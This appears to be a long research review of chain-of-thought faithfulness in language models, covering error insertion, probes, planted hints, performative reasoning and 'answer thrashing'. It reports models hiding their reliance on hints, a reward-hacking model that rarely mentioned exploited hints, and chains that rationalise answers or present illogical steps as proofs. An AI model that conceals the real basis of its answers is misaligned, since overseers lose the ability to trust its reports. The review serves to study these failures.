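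Some corrections may go unexplained because of how the models usually present their answers. With an instruction to notice and fix any mistakes, Claude's explained recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%. When Yee and colleagues scattered ten random wrong characters through the earlier text, Claude recovered from over 98% of the errors, nearly always without comment. It may have treated the wrong number as another typo to ignore.

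The written reasoning influenced the answer more when it repeated an error. GPT-4 recovered from 79% of single calculation errors on GSM8K, but only 26% when the wrong number appeared twice. Similarly, Ballon and colleagues found that models given part of another model's chain of thought kept its wrong answer more often when they saw more of the chain.

Inserted errors are also not very typical of the mistakes models make on their own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong chains that GPT-4 had produced without inserted errors, and only seven contained a calculation error that carried through to the answer. Another six skipped intermediate steps in a way that resembled the unexplained recoveries.

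### Tracing a calculation inside the model

Researchers can also look for the calculation in the model's hidden states without changing the text. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. After seeing three solved examples, the models wrote B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. Every value was a single digit, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

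Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable, position and layer to read the variable's value. For Qwen2.5-7B, no probe applied to the question read A with more than 17.9% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. During the chain, the best probe reached at least 97%. The model had made more progress on B before it began writing, with probes reaching 50.5%, but it evidently hadn't worked out the final answer. All nine models they tested showed this pattern.

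They then tested what the answer depended on with activation patching, which copies hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another. If the second run gives the first problem's answer, the copied states contain something that determines it. Copying states from the chain often changed the answer in this way, especially states from the latest equation that contained a needed value. Copying states from the question had little effect.

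This is good evidence that the models computed the answer step by step as they wrote. However, Kudo and colleagues kept the written chain fixed during patching, so the question could affect the answer directly but not by changing what the model wrote. They also chose problems that need written steps and showed the models what those steps should look like. On such problems, as on AQuA, a model largely has to rely on its text. When Llama-3.2-3B made mistakes, the probes often showed the right value earlier, which closely resembles answer loss.

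### Planting a cue in the question

An answer can depend on the chain even when something the chain never mentions shaped both. To test this, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position for the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains and instead wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

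Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, with six kinds of hint in MMLU and GPQA questions. They counted a hint as used if the model gave a different answer without it and the hinted answer with it. The result is a simple ratio:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the chain mentions the hint / all changed answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

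Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. In two kinds, he told the model that a Stanford professor favoured the option or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In three others, he presented it as the answer in the question's metadata, in the automatic grader or in an answer key obtained without authorisation. In the sixth, he only moved the option to position A. This rarely changed an answer, and he left it out of the rates.

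The other five kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

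Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the rate Chen and colleagues found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. The judging method certainly affects the rate. For all of these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain had relied on the hint. A looser method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent only the remaining chains to other models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. The two methods would probably give different results for a chain that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently.

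There may also be errors in the other direction. Young gave the judges in the looser method at most 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) of each chain, and most of the models typically wrote more than that. If Claude was given the same shortened text, it would have missed any acknowledgements in the rest of the chain.

Reasoning models generally do better on these tests than ordinary ones. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, when the professor cue changed its answer, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash acknowledged the cue about half the time, compared with 13% for the best ordinary model. When a black square marked the suggested option, the reasoning version acknowledged it in 28% of cases, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model. But when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models rarely or never acknowledged it.

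These rates are for the chain of thought. Users may see only the final response, which mentions hints much less often. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, in 55.4% of 10,506 hint-influenced cases, the model mentioned the hint in the chain but not in the response. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. These counts come from keyword matching, so they show where the hint was mentioned, not whether the model admitted relying on it. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

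### What an unmentioned cue can mean

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a cue may still be accurate, because the cue may not have affected the answer. *Inference-Time-Compute* reports that models changed their answers 1–5% of the time through chance or small changes in the prompt, while the cues it studied changed 10–30%. If a cue appears to change 10% of answers and chance accounts for 3 of those 10 points, the cue didn't cause 30% of the changes. Helpful hints raise a similar problem, because a model that could have solved a puzzle anyway may not have needed the hint. Young cites a finding by Cornish and Rogers that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

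Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that leaves out a cue that changed the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. By the usual test, at least 80% of the chains they collected from three small Llama and Gemma models were unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with three dots, over 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models had depended on many of the chains that had failed the test.

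A cue can also influence the answer through the chain without being mentioned in it. After reading that a professor prefers option B, a model might list only the points in favour of B and then choose B because of them. Zaman and Srivastava tested for this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the cue's effect that passes through the chain from the part that reaches the answer directly. They found that some of the effect can pass through chains that never mention the cue. In the professor example, the written reasoning would help to produce the answer but wouldn't explain why the model considered only the points in favour of B.

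Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is less convincing. They sampled each question many times and measured the chance that at least one of several chains mentioned the cue. For the professor cue, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They see the increase as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since more attempts shouldn't help if the model is unfaithful. But a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its chains would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Someone who reads a single chain would still usually miss the cue's influence. With the other cues, extra attempts made little difference.

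Zaman and Srivastava disagree with Barez and colleagues partly over the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues count completeness as a condition of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat the two separately. The distinction is useful for understanding answer loss, because a chain could correctly show that a model moved from 35 to 43 by adding the children, yet leave out whatever made it consider another addition.

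### Contradictions without a planted cue

Hint experiments look for one influence that the researchers planted, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any influence. They put pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", to 15 leading models and one model without chat training. They filtered out ambiguous cases, so that answering yes to both or no to both would be a contradiction.

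One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was further south, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was further south, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Either argument might look reasonable alone, but a model that applied the first consistently would have answered yes to the second question.

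Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, and it had to do worse on the question where that lean favoured the wrong answer. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

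These rates look far better than those from hint experiments, but the two can't be compared directly. The hint experiments count only answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many where nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Their strict conditions also exclude weaker contradictions.

A contradictory pair doesn't prove that the model settled on its answer before generating reasons for it. Changing the order of the names could change which facts the model recalls, and each chain might then accurately reflect the facts recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely, because the contradictions follow the model's general bias and probes could partly detect that bias before the reasoning began. They call what they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which is necessary for an accurate account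 of the internal process but doesn't guarantee one.

They also found that in hard mathematics, models sometimes jumped to a correct answer through a clearly illogical step and presented the result as proven. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical, though it had not acknowledged the flaw in its own chain of thought.

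## When the text, the hidden states and the final answer disagree

A chain of thought can be free of mistakes and still mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. But a probe had given option B a probability of over 90% before the chain began, and this probability didn't change while the model compared the options.

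*Reasoning Theater* calls this "performative" reasoning. The model keeps writing as if it were still looking for an answer, although its hidden states already strongly favour one. The paper compares three ways to predict a model's final answer from the early part of its chain:

- An attention probe reads the hidden states at all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one.
- A forced answer gives the model's choice among the four options at that point.
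- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text. Its instructions are to predict the model's choice without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" until the text leans towards an option.

All three predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

A probe that read only one token at a time was 32% accurate on the MMLU questions, compared with 88% for the attention probe. The favoured answer evidently can't be read from every token, which may be why simpler probes miss it.

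### Easy and hard questions

The tests covered DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two question sets, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU that labels faulty questions so researchers can exclude them. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

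To put a number on this, the paper compares how fast each method's accuracy rises as the chain gets longer. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the answer becomes readable by the other method:

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
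| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss-120b's figures on the harder test are still more than half of those on the easier one.

The contrast probably arises because most MMLU questions ask for a fact, which a model can often retrieve in a single pass, while GPQA Diamond questions usually take several steps. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain.

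The rest of a chain may still have been useful even if an early prediction of its answer turns out to be right. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice will usually get the same total, so an onlooker could predict the final figure after the first attempt. The second attempt is still a check, because it would have exposed a mistake. Part of the monitor's delay also comes from its instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

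Stopping the chains early gives better evidence that much of the text was unnecessary. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's chains as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens. So even on questions that seem to need reasoning, much of the chain comes after the answer has become predictable.

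*Reasoning Theater* relates this to the training of reasoning models, which mainly rewards correct final answers. Such training encourages models to stay on topic but does little to make them state their answers promptly.

### Whether "wait" marks a change

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b reconsidered less often when their hidden states were settled, which suggests that phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider" are not just part of the performance. Gemini labelled the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses had 2.0 such steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the other responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

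Changes of direction are therefore about half as common when the probe is confident throughout. This is much weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the hidden states. The comparison also doesn't separate responses with a shift from those without one, because the less confident group includes any response in which the probe stayed at a steady 80%.

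Some examples do fit the stronger claim. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted option B, which follows Python 2 rules, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model began to consider the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved away from B.

Across many chains, the timing was less consistent. The researchers looked for sudden shifts, in which the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, and checked whether the model reconsidered in the next ten steps. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. gpt-oss-120b showed a different pattern again, and all the results depended heavily on the chosen threshold and number of steps. So the word "wait" in a single chain is only weak evidence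 that the favoured answer has changed.

### Comparing text and hidden states at each step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the same kind of delay in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. After each step, they used a logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the hidden states. They counted the model as committed to that answer if the probability was above 30%, and the text as having reached it once the answer appeared anywhere in the chain.

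Their score is the share of steps at which the text and the hidden states agree. Suppose that, in a chain of ten steps, the probability passes 30% at step 3 and the answer appears in the text at step 8. The two agree at steps 1, 2 and 8 to 10, so the score is 50%.

The average was 61.9%, but scores varied oddly between models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 90% with 7 billion parameters, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. The other six models also scored either about 90% or at most 25%. A real difference in how models reason is unlikely to fall and then rise with size like this, so the format of the answers may have affected the measurement.

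Li and colleagues recorded 168,302 mismatches and labelled 58% of them "confabulated steps", in which the text and the hidden states disagreed but the probability of the correct answer barely changed. They interpret these as steps the model wrote after committing to its answer. But the probability could also be steady because it stayed low. If the correct answer appeared early in the text and the model never favoured it, the following steps would fit the same description, even though the text reached the answer before the hidden states. In fact, 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", the paper's term for cases where the hidden states reach the answer at least two steps before the text.

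They also tested whether these confabulated steps mattered, using only those that fitted no other category. Replacing them with other text changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a chain at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting the same chain at a random step, though this could partly be because confabulated steps come later. The replacement test is good evidence that many of these steps contribute little to the answer, regardless of what was happening in the hidden states.

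Another experiment tested whether the signal affects the answer. If *h* is a hidden state and *d* is the direction for the correct answer, scaled to length one, they replaced *h* with

h − α(h · d)d

With α = 1, this removes the part of the hidden state that points towards the correct answer. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, a planning test, the intervention changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of 20 cases. But Li and colleagues tried values of α up to 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. With α = 10, the formula reverses the signal and makes it nine times as strong. The result therefore shows that changing the hidden state along this direction can change the answer, but not how much the signal contributes in an ordinary run.

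A chain of thought can be useful even when agreement is low. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 98.3% of the ProsQA questions right with an agreement score of 33%. Across five models, a chain of thought tended to raise accuracy more where agreement was lower (correlation −0.42), though the correlation depended mainly on ProsQA.

### A right answer that the model writes but does not give

The text can also be ahead of the model's decision, as it was in the ticket problem. Whether it is really ahead depends on how it treats the right answer.

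*Reasoning Theater* draws this distinction well in its instructions for the monitor. Describing or analysing an option counts as neutral, wording such as "this must be" counts in its favour, and ruling it out counts against it. By these rules, the text contains a brief acceptance of the right answer in the ticket problem, but none in the toy-car or piano questions.

Running a monitor with these rules on the riddle logs of Mizumoto and colleagues could show how often the models accepted the right answer in writing before giving a different one. Where the text only mentioned or rejected the right answer, the final answer may be consistent with what the model wrote.

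Mizumoto and colleagues argue that memorisation can't easily explain the losses in their study, because a model that had seen the right answer in training should be more likely to endorse it. That seems reasonable for memorised right answers, but a memorised wrong answer could make a model less likely to endorse the right one. This appears to have happened during the training of Claude Opus 4.6.

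### Answer thrashing

In one training transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the area of a triangle and reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. The model worked this out repeatedly but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it multiplied both sides by −2, got 24, and then gave the area as 48.

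Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in the model's system card, published in February 2026. It often saw this on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. In this case, training had rewarded 48 more than 24, which would make the model more likely to answer 48 to this problem even when its own calculation led to 24.

Two ways of examining the model's internal computation supported this explanation. An attribution graph, which estimates how patterns in the hidden states contribute to an output, traced the answer to a "say 48" pattern that was active while the model was still reading the problem. An activation oracle, which puts hidden states into words, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. This evidence is detailed but covers one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't say how many others it analysed this way.

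A faulty key can also make an automatic count of answer loss wrong. This key marks the transcript's final answer, 48, as correct. If the model had finished with 24 instead, the count would have included this chain among those that reached the keyed answer and then lost it.

In answer thrashing, unlike the losses discussed earlier, the model did recognise the right answer in the sense used in this report. It explicitly labelled 24 as correct and 48 as a mistake. Recognising the answer was therefore not enough to make the model endorse it.

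In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports thrashing on variable names in code as well as on answers, and now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page about the card, describes two of its examples. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when its reasoning supported 405 or 810. In the other, it kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

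Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct output, so most of these cases are not lost answers. Occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, and expects little of it in ordinary use. Thrashing this rare can't account for the 3.4% loss rate that Zhou and colleagues found in a smaller model.

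Anthropic also averaged signals associated with emotions over 40 examples from Mythos Preview. Signals for stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first gave the wrong output and returned to normal when it recovered. This suggests that the hidden states reflect the conflict from the first error. It doesn't show that the signals represent correctness, because all the examples were cases of thrashing and most of their text was about the repeated error.

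### From a lost answer to a claim about faithfulness

Mizumoto and colleagues use lost answers to argue against the view that a chain of thought is only a justification, written after the model has settled on its answer. Their argument has two premises:

1. A chain written only to justify a settled answer would have no reason to include a right answer that contradicts it.
2. Some chains do include the right answer and end with a wrong one.

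They conclude that these chains were not written only to justify the final answer.

The first premise is too strong. People defending a decision often mention the alternatives to dismiss them, and language models learn from a lot of such text. In the "New World Order" chain, a model did something similar, discussing every option three times while the probe kept predicting B with high confidence. If the model had settled on a wrong answer, the right one would still have appeared in the chain, without the model ever seriously considering it.

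Riddles make the premise more plausible than multiple-choice questions do, because the right answer isn't in the prompt and the model has to come up with it. But a model could also come up with an alternative just to reject it. The second premise depends on a string search, so any errors in the search would make it less reliable.

Mizumoto and colleagues anticipate the objection about rejected alternatives. They reply that if a model considers the right answer and rejects it, it has still failed to recognise that answer as correct, so their distinction between producing an answer and endorsing it holds.

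This defends their claim about recognition but gives up the argument about faithfulness. If the model rejected the right answer only to justify a choice it had already made, the chain is the kind of justification they wanted to rule out. The rejection would also be poor evidence about recognition, because the reasons in the text might not have affected how the model assessed the answer.

### What a probe could settle

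To decide between these readings, researchers would need to follow both the right answer and the eventual wrong answer through the chain. The invented percentages below show three patterns they might find, with the probability of the right answer first and that of the wrong answer second:

| What happened | Before the right answer appears | Just after it appears | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model favoured the wrong answer throughout | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 | 2 / 95 |
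| The model came to favour the right answer, then dropped it | 30 / 20 | 85 / 10 | 5 / 90 |
| The model favoured neither until late in the chain | 15 / 15 | 20 / 15 | 10 / 80 |

The first pattern would support the view that the chain justifies an answer the model had already settled on. Mizumoto and colleagues need the second pattern to show that the search was real and that the model found the right answer and then lost it. In the third, the search is also real, but the model never favoured the right answer, so no stopping point would reliably have produced it.

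Neither *Reasoning Theater* nor Li and colleagues report this comparison for lost answers. *Reasoning Theater* gives probabilities for all four options, but it averages them over chains or sorts the chains by confidence, and does not separate out the chains that contain the right answer but end with a wrong one. Li and colleagues follow only the correct answer, so they could see it rise and fall but could not tell whether the model had favoured a particular wrong answer all along.

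The attention probe would also need different training. It learned to predict each model's final answer from random points in the chain. When a chain ended wrong, the probe was therefore trained to predict the wrong answer even at points where the model would have given the right one if stopped there. A high early probability for the wrong answer could mean that the chain was likely to end with that answer, rather than that the model had already chosen it. Finish accuracy and stop-now accuracy differ in the same way.

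Forced answers come closer to showing what the model favours at the time, and have already produced some clear examples of the second pattern. In the two clearest losses that Zhou and colleagues resampled, the model usually gave the right answer when stopped but rarely kept it when it continued. Those chains can't have been justifications of a wrong answer the model had favoured from the start. But these examples come from a small model working on mathematics, and they don't show how often this happens with riddles.

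Forced answers have their own bias, because a model may repeat the latest result in the text. *Reasoning Theater* found that in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill models, forced answers became less accurate predictors in the second half of the chain, while the probe did not. Using both methods would help show whether the favoured answer had really changed.

The experiment could be run on at least one of the models in the riddle study. Mizumoto and colleagues counted 48 losses for DeepSeek-R1-0528, the same version that *Reasoning Theater* studied. Anyone with enough hardware can examine its hidden states. The existing probes can't be reused, because they choose among four letters and riddles have open-ended answers. But researchers could force the model to answer just before and just after each right candidate in the logs, and several more times before the end.

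Even the first pattern would not prove that the whole chain was a justification, because a final answer can be predictable from the start even when the text contains a real calculation that leads to a different answer. In the triangle problem, the "say 48" pattern was active before the reasoning began, so a suitable probe might well have predicted 48 at that point. Yet the chain derived 24 several times and described 48 as a mistake.

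### Search, reasons and reliance

A chain of thought can accurately show which answers a model considered without showing why it dropped one. The triangle transcript correctly shows that the calculation gives 24 and that 48 doesn't follow from it. But the only explanations it contains for writing 48 are an accident and a demon. Anthropic thinks the model wrote 48 because training had rewarded that wrong answer.

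More generally, when a model loses a right answer, its chain may be good evidence of where the answer appeared but not of what went wrong afterwards. A developer who believed the stated reason for rejecting the answer might try to correct a misunderstanding when the real cause was a faulty training label.

A correct line in a chain also doesn't show that the model relied on it. In the triangle problem, the last step before the final answer was correct, but the answer didn't follow from it. Even when the final answer is right, the model may not have used the written steps, as with the memorised perimeter in the earlier example. To test whether Claude relies on its derivation of 24, someone could change the equation in the chain to −½S = −15, which gives S = 30, and let the model continue. An answer of 30 would show that it was following the written equation. If it still answered 48, the equation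 would have had little effect on the answer. An answer of 24 would be harder to interpret, because the model might have remembered that number or noticed the change and corrected it without saying so.
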